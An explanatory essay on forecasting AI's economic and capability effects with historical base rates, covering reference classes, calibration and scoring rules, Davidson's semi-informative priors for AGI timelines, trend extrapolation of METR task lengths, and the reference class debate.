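# Using historical base rates to forecast the effects of AI and keep policy claims in proportion

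## Base rates, reference classes and calibration

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. Insurers use base rates to price policies, and doctors use them to interpret test results. Forecasters can use them to estimate the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) by asking how often occupations have vanished or how long earlier technologies took to spread. Most of the difficulty with AI is in choosing the reference class, because AI slightly resembles many earlier things but isn't closely similar to any of them.

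Suppose a labour minister wants to know whether to budget for retraining, and an analyst has to judge a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. In February 2026 Suleyman talked to the Financial Times about people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers. He said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

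### Choosing the past cases

An analyst might start from a count in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016). James Bessen, a researcher at Boston University, checked which of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census had disappeared by 2010. According to Time's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*, he could attribute only one disappearance largely to automation, that of the elevator operator. That is a base rate of about 0.4 percent over sixty years.

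But Suleyman was talking about tasks, and an occupation can survive the loss of most of its tasks. Bookkeepers, for example, stopped adding columns by hand long ago, but the occupation still exists. So the analyst might instead look at earlier general-purpose technologies and ask how long workplaces took to reorganise around them. Or the analyst could set jobs aside and look at how fast AI systems have been improving. Suleyman's forecast looks absurd when compared with the occupation count, but much less strange when compared with recent AI progress.

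Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, illustrated the same problem with a publisher who wants to predict a book's sales. There are enough hardcover novels to give a reliable spread of outcomes, but they have little in common. Other books by the same author are a more natural comparison, but the new book's sales could easily fall outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might work best. There is no formula for choosing a reference class, and if two defensible classes give very different answers, an analyst should report both.

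A base rate often serves as a prior, the probability a person assigns before considering the evidence specific to a case. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished base-rate data, which describe outcomes in similar cases, from priors, which may also rest on theory or a hunch. The prior matters a great deal when the evidence is weak. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and a test catches every case but also comes back positive for 20 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the 10 who are ill and 198 who are well would test positive, so a person with a positive result has just under a 5 percent chance of being ill. An impressive product demonstration is roughly this kind of test, because many products that never change an industry also demonstrate well.

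### The planning fallacy

The inside view is an estimate based on the causes, plans and mechanisms specific to a case. The outside view starts from the record of similar cases, before considering the details of this one. Kahneman and Tversky, who called these the "internal" and "external" approaches, argued that people rely on the inside view even when a good record is available. Psychologists have since studied this habit in the laboratory as base-rate neglect.

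Their main example was the planning fallacy. Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take, despite long experience of missing their own deadlines, and engineers do the same when they estimate repairs to power stations. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people also make the error when they are penalized for underestimating. Kahneman and Tversky traced it to the way planners think. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, so the planner sets each one aside and underestimates the chance that at least one will occur. With ten independent obstacles, each 10 percent likely, the chance of meeting at least one is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent. Adding slack seldom fixes the estimate, because planners add it to the original figure and stay too close to it. A planner who asks how long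 such projects usually take doesn't need to list the obstacles.

Suleyman's reasoning was an inside view. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reported that it started from the exponential growth of computing power, which would make models better than most human programmers. But for AI to do most of an accountant's tasks by mid-2027, firms also have to buy the systems and connect them to their records, and clients and regulators have to accept work that no person has checked. Give six such conditions an 80 percent chance each, treat them as independent, and the chance that all six hold is about 26 percent. (They aren't really independent. One very capable model might clear several of them at once, so 26 percent could be too low.)

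Kahneman and Tversky wrote that forecasters are especially likely to ignore the historical record when they feel a case is unique. People often say AI is unique, and they may be right. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions, such as when leukemia will be cured, have almost no relevant record. For hard cases, they suggested forecasting a different quantity that can be compared across cases. New products differ too much to compare their costs, for example, but the percentage by which projects overrun their budgets is comparable across industries. For AI, an analyst could ask by how much past automation deadlines were missed, as a share of the time promised.

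Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw the inside view away. In their example an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. The editor also reckons to be right 80 percent of the time about which of two manuscripts will sell better. They turn that into a rough measure of predictability, $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$, and move the estimate toward the average accordingly:

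$$4{,}000 + 0.6 \times (12{,}000 - 4{,}000) = 8{,}800$$

An editor who could do no better than chance should predict 4,000 for every book. This procedure will hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by raising many false alarms, which in most situations is not worthwhile. That is probably true for a publisher, but a minister may care mainly about exceptional outcomes and may consider a false alarm much less harmful than a miss. Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure only as a suggestion and noted that nobody had systematically evaluated it.

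### Calibration and scoring

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. People are often poorly calibrated. Kahneman and Tversky cited studies in which participants gave a range that they were 98 percent sure contained an unknown quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2 percent of the time, but it typically did so more than 25 percent of the time. Weather forecasters were an exception. They make the same sort of prediction every day and see the result the next, so they can learn how well a given pattern predicts the weather.

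AI forecasters get much less practice of that kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers checked it.

A useful forecast is informative as well as calibrated. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster who says 90 percent on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest, with rain following at those rates, is also calibrated, and these forecasts do help people decide. The same applies to ranges. A prediction that AI will do between 1 and 90 percent of office tasks in 2027 will very likely prove right, but the range is too wide for a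 ministry to plan around.

The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. In the rainy town, the forecaster who always gives the same probability averages 0.21, and the informative one averages 0.09. Here is the calculation for two imaginary forecasters, Ruth and Paul, on five invented questions about the coming year.

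| Event | Happened? | Ruth | Ruth's penalty | Paul | Paul's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes a named accountancy exam | Yes | 70% | 0.0900 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| The tax office accepts returns no person has checked | No | 20% | 0.0400 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Most surveyed law firms use AI every week | Yes | 60% | 0.1600 | 90% | 0.0100 |
| Parliament bans AI from giving legal advice | No | 30% | 0.0900 | 5% | 0.0025 |
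| Office employment falls by a tenth | No | 20% | 0.0400 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.084** | | **0.184** |

Paul did better than Ruth on each of the first four questions and worse on the fifth. Five questions are far too few to show who is the better forecaster. Rare events make the problem worse, because many years can pass before one occurs and separates two forecasters' records.

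The logarithmic score punishes this kind of miss more heavily than the Brier score, whose penalty for one question never exceeds 1. The logarithmic penalty for each question is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Ruth averages 0.33 and Paul 0.65. On office employment, Paul gave the true outcome only 5 percent, for a penalty of 3.0. A probability of 0.1 percent would have brought a penalty of 6.9, and a probability of zero would have brought an infinite penalty, so that no run of later successes could repair the average.

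Neither score gives a forecaster a reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes an event has probability $q$ and announces $p$ can expect a Brier penalty of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest when $p = q$. The expected logarithmic score is also best when $p = q$. Nobody can apply either score to Suleyman's forecast as stated, because it includes no probability, list of tasks or test for "fully automated".

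### Capability, deployment and societal effect

The forecast also mixes up capability, deployment and societal effect, which Sarma and colleagues keep separate. Capability is what AI systems can do, and a capability exists as soon as one system has it, even if that system is used only inside the company that built it. Deployment is how far people use that capability in products and daily work. Societal effect is what changes as a result, such as employment or productivity. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

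Suleyman made a claim about capability when he spoke of "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks". His phrase "fully automated" sounds like a claim about deployment. Fortune's headline on Angelo's article then had "all white-collar work" automated, and the article made a claim about societal effect, that people with law degrees and MBAs would be out of luck. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* reported that in June Suleyman insisted on a "very important distinction" between tasks and jobs. In *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, Mousicos (2026) reported him as saying he had expected AI to help people complete tasks rather than replace their roles. That is hard to reconcile with "fully automated", but he did withdraw the claim about jobs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had admitted a similar error in May, saying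 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and that his "intuitions were just off". His admission was about jobs, so it is not evidence that AI systems had turned out less capable than he thought.

It is easy to start from a true finding and end up with an unsupported claim. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on the regular work of their own employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. An official might shorten this to "AI can do two thirds of a researcher's work". That goes too far, because the score is a share of the points on a grading scheme, and a person may still need to redo a report that earns 65 percent of them. A speechwriter might then write that "companies will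 hand two thirds of research work to AI", which assumes something about costs and trust that Hong and colleagues did not measure. Someone who goes on to say that "two thirds of research jobs will go" also assumes that cheaper research won't increase demand for it. The 65 percent is still a striking capability result, given that AI failed every task in an earlier, smaller trial by their colleague Anson Ho.

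History gives only a loose guide to how long AI's effects will lag behind its capabilities. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first firms adopted electricity, but they warn against assuming the same delay for AI. Companies can distribute software almost instantly (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), and sufficiently capable systems might help with their own deployment.

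### Extrapolation and grandiose claims

Trend extrapolation projects a measured series forward at its past rate of change. Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an AI system fails half the time. In January 2026 the best measured system reached about five hours. That figure had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the pace had picked up and guessed 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours.

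By early March a new model's estimated figure was about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running short of tasks hard enough to tell strong systems apart. Even so, because the forecast was based on a measured series, Cotra could explain where the number came from and see within two months that it was probably wrong.

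Speculative extrapolation uses a chain of assumed steps to go beyond any measured series. A forecaster might reason that systems able to do month-long tasks will take over AI research, that research will then speed up tenfold, and that economic growth will speed up as a result. The task lengths have data behind them, but the tenfold figure is an assumption, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Sarma and colleagues find the same weakness in Biological Anchors, Cotra's 2020 model, which dates the arrival of human-level AI by estimating when available computing power will match the brain's. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and the model relies on an undemonstrated assumption that matching the brain would be enough. Its middle estimate was around 2050, and analysts who put newer data into such models now get dates around 2030, so a speculative forecast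 can also err on the side of caution. Its author should give readers a list of the assumed steps.

A grandiose claim, here, is one stated more strongly than its evidence supports, in either direction. "This changes everything" is almost always grandiose, because no evidence bears on everything. "This will never work" is grandiose about as often, because the speaker assigns zero probability to success by any future version of the technology. Under the logarithmic score, a single success would then bring an infinite penalty. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, comes close to making this kind of claim. Sarma and colleagues summarize LeCun as arguing that language models which produce text one word-piece at a time are fundamentally incapable of human-level intelligence. LeCun's reasons include that such models lack a model of the world and cannot plan. The claim covers only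 this design, and LeCun has said that human-level AI by some route could take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. But showing that the design is "fundamentally incapable" requires an argument that rules out every improvement to it, and listing what present systems lack doesn't do that.

Critics of bold forecasts can overreach in the same way. In The Straits Times' *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (2026), Sarah O'Connor called Suleyman's prediction "profoundly incorrect yet also quite useful", arguing that such predictions underrate what other people's jobs involve. This inside-view argument is reasonable, and O'Connor may well turn out to be right. But the column appeared in September 2026, five months before the earliest deadline, when the strongest claim anyone could have supported was "very unlikely".

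A forecast can overclaim even when the probability it gives is low. Bessen counted one occupation in 271 that disappeared through automation over sixty years. An analyst who relied only on that count and gave a particular occupation a 10 percent chance of disappearing through automation by 2036 would be claiming far more than the count supports.

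## How to calculate a forecast from past frequencies and trends

Bessen's count of lost occupations was one. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), the count is zero, at least under the strict definition that the researcher Tom Davidson adopted in 2021: software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. A forecaster who used zero as the probability would have to call AGI impossible, just as a forecaster in 1902 would have had to rule out powered flight. The forecaster therefore first needs a way to estimate a sensible probability of success from a record that contains only failures.

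### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how someone who knows nothing about astronomy, but has seen the sun rise every day so far, should estimate the chance that it will rise tomorrow. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, $p$, and assumed that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 was equally likely before any observations.

The same reasoning works for failures. The probability of $n$ failures in a row is the average of $(1-p)^n$ over all the possible values of $p$:

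$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The probability of $n+1$ failures in a row is likewise $1/(n+2)$. Dividing this by $1/(n+1)$, the probability of $n failures in a row, gives the chance that the next trial also fails, $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so the chance that it succeeds is $1/(n+2)$. An easy way to remember this is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then take the frequency of success.

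Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried the rule on AGI. The field of AI research dates from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 it had 64 failed years behind it. That makes the chance of success in the next year 1/66, and the chance over the sixteen years to the end of 2036 is

$$1 - \frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81} = 1-\frac{65}{81} \approx 20\%$$

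The 20 percent is too optimistic because the rule's starting point is far too optimistic. Applied in 1956, with no failures yet on record, the rule would have given the scientists at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of building AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance of building it within ten. People already knew then that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year.

The rule also gives different answers for different units of time, because it assigns the first trial a 50 percent chance of success however short the trial is. If a trial lasts two years, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83 percent, and if it lasts a month, the chance is 99 percent.

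For the same reason, Davidson distrusts the common assumption that something which has lasted for some number of years will probably last about as long again. By that reasoning, a month-old building would probably come down in about a month, but most buildings stand for decades.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy was to keep Laplace's arithmetic and replace the even odds with something better informed. The forecaster chooses four inputs:

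- The first-trial probability, $p$, is the chance of success on the first attempt. (From here on $p$ means this starting estimate.)
- The number of virtual successes, $v$, fixes how firmly the forecaster holds that estimate. A higher $v$ means that failures change it less.
- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial might be a calendar year, or a given increase in research effort.

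Together $p$ and $v$ amount to an imaginary record of $v$ successes in $v/p$ trials. Add $n$ real failures, and the chance of success on the next trial is

$$\frac{v}{v/p+n}=\frac{1}{1/p+n/v}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $p = 1/2$ and $v = 1$. The formula also reproduces Davidson's examples, in which someone who starts at an annual probability of 1/100 and sees 100 years of failure drops to 1/200 if $v = 1$, 1/110 if $v = 10$, and 1/1,100 if $v = 0.1$. Davidson thought that $v = 0.1$ gave far too much weight to the failures, and that $v = 10$ gave them far too little because a century without success is somewhat surprising at the starting probability. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

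If no system has yet met the definition, the count stands at 70 failed years at the end of 2026. With $p=1/300$ and $v=1$, the chance for 2027 is $1/(300+70)$, or 0.27 percent. Each further failure lowers the chance a little, so the figure for the 24 years to the end of 2050 is slightly less than 24 times that:

$$1-\frac{369}{370}\times\frac{370}{371}\times\cdots\times\frac{392}{393}=1-\frac{369}{393}\approx 6.1\%$$

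| First-trial probability | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 25% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 6.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 2.2% |

The forecast depends almost entirely on $p$, and Davidson had little evidence for it. He drew on four reference classes. The most relevant, in his view, was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and derived estimates ranging from 1/3,000 to 1/50, partly because a list of successes leaves out the projects that failed. Inventions that transformed work and society suggested an upper limit of about 1/130, but he counted only two. A third class, all the transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020, served as a check, because a high $p$ would imply that several of them should arrive every decade.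 The best data came from famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year, but he considered this class the least like AGI. He settled on 1/300, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and said that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

(Readers who meet the framework through Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an otherwise helpful illustrated guide, should know that it misstates this input as 4 percent. That is the output for 2036. As an input it would give 15 percent.)

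### Counting researchers and computing power

Calendar years are a poor measure of research effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also counted each 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years so far as a trial. He defined an ordinary year as one with 4.3 percent growth, the average for US research effort since 1930. AI research seemed to be growing at about 11 percent a year, which gives about two and a half times as many trials. The 64 past years therefore count as roughly 159 ordinary years, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as roughly 40. Using these numbers in the formula with $p=1/300$ raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4 percent to 8 percent.

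Computing power has a bigger effect. For computation, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To convert this into research effort, Davidson used the finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. A factor of 44 is about five and a half halvings, so in his central case he treated five doublings of computation as equivalent to one doubling of research.

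The largest amount of computation used for AI doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020, taking what a dollar would buy in 1956 as the starting point. If five doublings of computation count as much as one doubling of research, that growth equals about 193 ordinary years of research. Davidson then assumed that by 2036 computation would become 100 times cheaper and the largest training run would cost between 100 million and 100 billion dollars, compared with 4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. Under those assumptions, computation doubles another 11 to 21 times in sixteen years, which equals 37 to 69 ordinary years of research. The resulting chance of AGI by 2036 is 7 percent with the low budget and 12 or 13 percent with the high one.

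The choice of trial changes the date when the chance, starting from 2020, reaches 10 percent. With calendar years as the trials, that happens in 2061. With computation as the trial, and growing at the assumed pace, it happens around 2044 with the low budget and 2033 with the high one. Counting computation adds past failures, which lower the estimate, but the many trials expected in the coming years raise it by more.

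| Trial | Low $p$ | Central $p$ | High $p$ | High $p$, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are Davidson's published chances of AGI by 2036. The central figure for computing power is higher than the result calculated above because he averaged that calculation with versions that start the count much later or base their scale on biology, such as the computation a human brain performs in its first thirty years. His overall estimate was 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

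### Objections to counting trials

Research isn't a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success, because each year's work builds on the last, and AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 2017. Davidson agreed but argued that the unrealistic assumption did little harm. A forecaster could get the same numbers without the trials by stating a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will need. He also simulated a model in which researchers must complete a series of steps in order. When both models were given the same chance of success in the first hundred years, they agreed to within a factor of two after about fifty years.

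That agreement depends on the forecaster having no idea how many steps remain, which seems to me the main weakness. Davidson deliberately left out all evidence of how close AI has come, so his method gives the same probability whether the best programs play checkers or do a day's skilled work. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 cut his estimate for 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. Given how capable AI systems had become by 2026, the omission now probably makes the figures too low. He offered them as a prior to update with other evidence, and 0.27 percent would be a very poor final forecast for 2027.

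The framework is more useful for testing the common argument that AGI is unlikely because people have tried to build it for 70 years and failed. With $p = 1/300$, those failures lower the annual chance only from 0.33 to 0.27 percent. Sceptics who argue for a much lower chance have to defend the view that AGI always looked likely to take many centuries.

### Trends as base rates of change

Davidson noted that his method adds little when people can measure progress toward a goal. For example, the number of transistors on a chip has risen steadily, so a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a given level, without assigning each year a chance of success. Extending a trend also uses a kind of base rate, in which the past cases are earlier periods in the same series. The forecaster checks how much the quantity usually changed over periods as long as the one being forecast.

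Suppose AI systems can now handle tasks that take a person one hour. Three simple baselines give very different forecasts for two years from now. If nothing changes, the task length will still be one hour. If it has doubled every seven months over the whole record and continues to do so, it will reach $2^{24/7}$, or about 11 hours. If it has recently doubled every four months and continues at that rate, it will reach $2^{6} = 64$ hours.

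If a quantity has grown every year, a forecast of no change predicts that growth will stop, so it needs a reason even though it sounds cautious. Choosing between the long-run growth rate and the recent one is harder, because the long run has more data but the recent period may better resemble the next two years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time for the length of software tasks AI can complete at about 196 days over the whole series and about 131 days since 2023. Over two years, one hour would grow to about 13 hours at the first rate and 48 hours at the second.

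A forecast based on a single growth rate is still very uncertain. An earlier version of the same series had a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days, with an interval from 129 to 211 days. After two years, doubling every 129 days gives 51 hours, while doubling every 211 days gives 11. Small errors in a growth rate compound, so the range has to widen quickly as the forecast extends further ahead.

Knowing why a trend sped up can help a forecaster judge whether the faster pace will last. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicts that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. The logic is sound, since a small part of a budget can grow much faster than the whole budget only while it remains small. But the slowdown may not come on that schedule, and a forecaster who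 relies on it is using an argument about causes rather than just extending a trend. Forecasters can learn which baseline works best in practice by scoring forecasts against outcomes.

Percentages need different treatment because they can't go below 0 or above 100. If a system's score on a test rose from 60 to 80 percent in a year, a straight line reaches 100 percent next year and 120 percent the year after. A better method is to project the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They went from 1.5 to 4, and the same growth again gives 10.7, or a score of 91 percent, followed by 97 percent. (Even that may be too high if some of the test's answers are wrong.)

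Near zero, a straight line errs in the other direction and gives a forecast that is too low. A score that rises from 1 to 2 percent in a year would reach only 7 percent after five more years in a straight line. If the odds instead kept growing at the same rate, roughly doubling each year, it would reach about 41 percent. Forecasters who see almost no movement on a hard new test can easily underestimate later progress for this reason. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that top systems score close to the maximum.

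Unlike a test score, task length has no upper limit, which is one reason to forecast it instead. But a set of test tasks can only measure up to a certain length, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* puts METR's 12-hour estimate close to that limit. If the trend line flattens beyond that point, the forecaster has to find out whether AI progress slowed or the test had too few hard tasks to measure it.

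### Chains of assumptions

Many forecasts have no series of past data to draw on and depend on several things all happening. For example, if each of the six conditions for automating an accountant's work has an 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all six is $0.8^6$, or 26 percent. This kind of calculation is easy to abuse.

Multiplying is always correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

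$$P(A_1)\times P(A_2\mid A_1)\times P(A_3\mid A_1, A_2)\times\cdots$$

People tend to judge each step separately and multiply those figures, which is correct only if the steps are independent. Suppose instead that all six depend on whether a very capable model appears, which has a 70 percent chance. If it appears, each step has a 95 percent chance, and if it doesn't, each has 45 percent. Taken singly, every step still has an 80 percent chance. But the chance that all six happen is now

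$$0.7\times0.95^6+0.3\times0.45^6\approx 52\%$$

That is twice the earlier answer, from the same six judgments.

A chain also describes only one route to an outcome. If a second, independent route has the same 26 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is $1-0.74^2$, or about 45 percent. The total also depends on how many steps the author chooses. If the author splits six steps into twelve and still gives each a plausible-sounding 80 percent, the total falls to 7 percent, although nothing about the world has changed. Each half-step would need about 89 percent to keep the total the same.

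A forecast for AGI does not necessarily fall with each ability that AGI requires, such as human-level vision, planning or social skill. Davidson modelled AGI as several independent achievements, gave each its own semi-informative prior, and multiplied the probabilities. This made success in the early decades much less likely. But when he held the chance of AGI within a hundred years fixed, splitting AGI into two achievements raised the estimate for 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and splitting it into a hundred raised it to 6.9 percent, because probability had moved from the early years to the later ones.

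He held the hundred-year figure fixed because the past inventions he used to set it had also needed many separate advances. A base rate from completed projects already accounts for the usual number of steps, so a forecaster should lower it further only if this project has unusually many steps or if several clearly remain undone.

### The reference class problem

All these calculations begin with a choice of past cases. In 1876, the logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty of this choice with John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Smith's chance of living to sixty-one depends on whether we count him among Englishmen, fifty-year-olds or people with tuberculosis. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that versions of it affect all the main interpretations of probability, including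 both the view that probabilities are frequencies and the view that they are degrees of belief.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many individual predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. These methods help a bank assessing a million borrowers, but not someone forecasting when AGI will arrive. Forecasting human extinction is even harder because it has no past case.

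The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued for years about how to forecast events that have no close precedent. In a 2005 exchange on a mailing list, Yudkowsky held that there was no outside view of AI's arrival, meaning no forecast based on similar past cases, because no past situations were similar enough. Hanson disagreed in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005). He suggested collecting past predictions of events that people had called unprecedented and checking how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that people who already have an answer in mind will choose a class of past cases that supports it. Hanson replied that reasoning from the details of a case fails so often that a rough comparison with past cases usually works better.

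By 2010, people had proposed three rival reference classes for AI. A LessWrong user had grouped the idea of an AI-driven transformation with beliefs in the coming of a new world, whose success rate was allegedly zero. Hanson compared it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had brought much faster growth, and projected an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, said that if he had to choose a class, it would be the origin of life and the start of human design, after which almost nothing went on as before. He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Whatever happened, one of the three could claim afterwards to have chosen the right class.

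Yudkowsky accepted that base rates work for students who hand in their essays a day before the deadline, however early they plan to finish. The next essay resembles past essays as closely as they resemble one another. A self-improving AI differs from the invention of farming far more than one essay differs from another. He preferred to reason about causes and settle for weak, vague predictions. In the comments, Hanson denied trying to end the discussion and proposed that both sides examine how reliable their abstractions had been, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving".

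Yudkowsky's test of similarity seems right to me, and Hanson's four transitions fail it. But failing the test only shows that a class is weak evidence, and causal reasoning about unprecedented events is no better supported. A minister also can't do much with a vague prediction. The outside view can produce bold forecasts, although people often treat it as the sober option. Hanson used it to forecast an economy doubling in a fortnight.

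By 2021, people were using "outside view" to mean much more than reference classes. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, listed other methods that went by the name, including extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias by a guessed amount, and discounting a claim because it sounded like science fiction. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people were trusting untested methods because reference classes had done well in experiments. He proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and instead name the method they had used.

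One reviewer said that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and that asking speakers what they meant would be enough. Another found the terms useful for distinguishing reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder proposal sensible but stood by his own. The difference hardly matters for a written forecast, because either way the author should write "one of 271 occupations" or "a doubling every seven months" and let readers judge the comparison.

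### Using several classes

An analyst who reports more than one reference class can also weight them and show what each contributes. Davidson gave 30 percent of the initial weight to each of his three definitions of a trial and 10 percent to AGI being impossible. He set these weights by intuition and published a calculator so that readers could enter their own.

Weights should change as evidence comes in. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 for AGI. The chance of reaching 2020 without AGI was only 12 percent if the first-trial probability was 1/10, but 94 percent if it was 1/1,000. Because AGI had not arrived by 2020, the weights should by then be about 7, 36 and 56 percent. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4 percent, compared with 9.5 percent if the weights had stayed equal.

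The last step is to vary each input and see how much the forecast changes. With calendar-year trials, raising $p$ from 1/3,000 to 1/50 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.5 to 12 percent. With $p$ kept at 1/300, the chance is 4.2 percent. Halving the virtual successes lowers it to 3.6 percent, while starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises it from 4.2 to 4.8 percent, so more research on the right start date would not be worthwhile here.

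This kind of test can also expose a bad input. Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since then, adds thousands of failed years and cuts the chance to 0.2 percent. This gives too much weight to those years, because technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted each year by economic growth, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as about 220 trials, and the chance rose to 2.7 percent.

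The labour minister's analyst could do the same on one sheet of paper to estimate the chance that employment in accountancy will halve by 2036. Suppose, using invented figures, that the estimate is 2 percent based on large occupations in general, 15 percent based on clerical trades whose main task software took over, and 50 percent based on a projection from recent AI progress. With weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the weighted average is 15.5 percent. Swapping the first and last weights raises it to about 30 percent, while doubling the 2 percent figure adds at most one percentage point. The minister can see that the estimate depends mainly on the weight given to recent AI progress, and can ask the analyst to defend that choice.

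## Experiments on whether base-rate methods improve accuracy

Psychologists first studied whether people use a base rate when they are given one. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's best-known problems, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. Green cabs make up 85 percent of the city's cabs and Blue cabs 15 percent. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court finds that this witness names the right colour 80 percent of the time in similar light. Participants estimate how likely it is that the cab was Blue.

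The most common answer was 80 percent, which is the reliability of the witness. But in 100 such accidents, 15 would involve Blue cabs, and the witness would call 12 of them Blue. The other 85 would involve Green cabs, and the witness would call 17 of those Blue. So of the 29 cabs the witness calls Blue, only 12, or 41 percent, would be Blue, and the cab in the accident was probably Green.

The size of this error depends on the wording. In another version of Kahneman and Tversky's story, the two companies were the same size, but Green cabs were involved in 85 percent of accidents. The arithmetic was the same, but the typical answer fell to about 60 percent, perhaps because people could now imagine reckless Green drivers and see why the base rate mattered. In a 1995 study by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, participants solved 16 percent of problems stated in percentages,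 but 46 percent when the same problems gave counts, such as "12 out of 15". A 2017 review of many such experiments found lower success rates, about 4 percent with percentages and 24 percent with counts.

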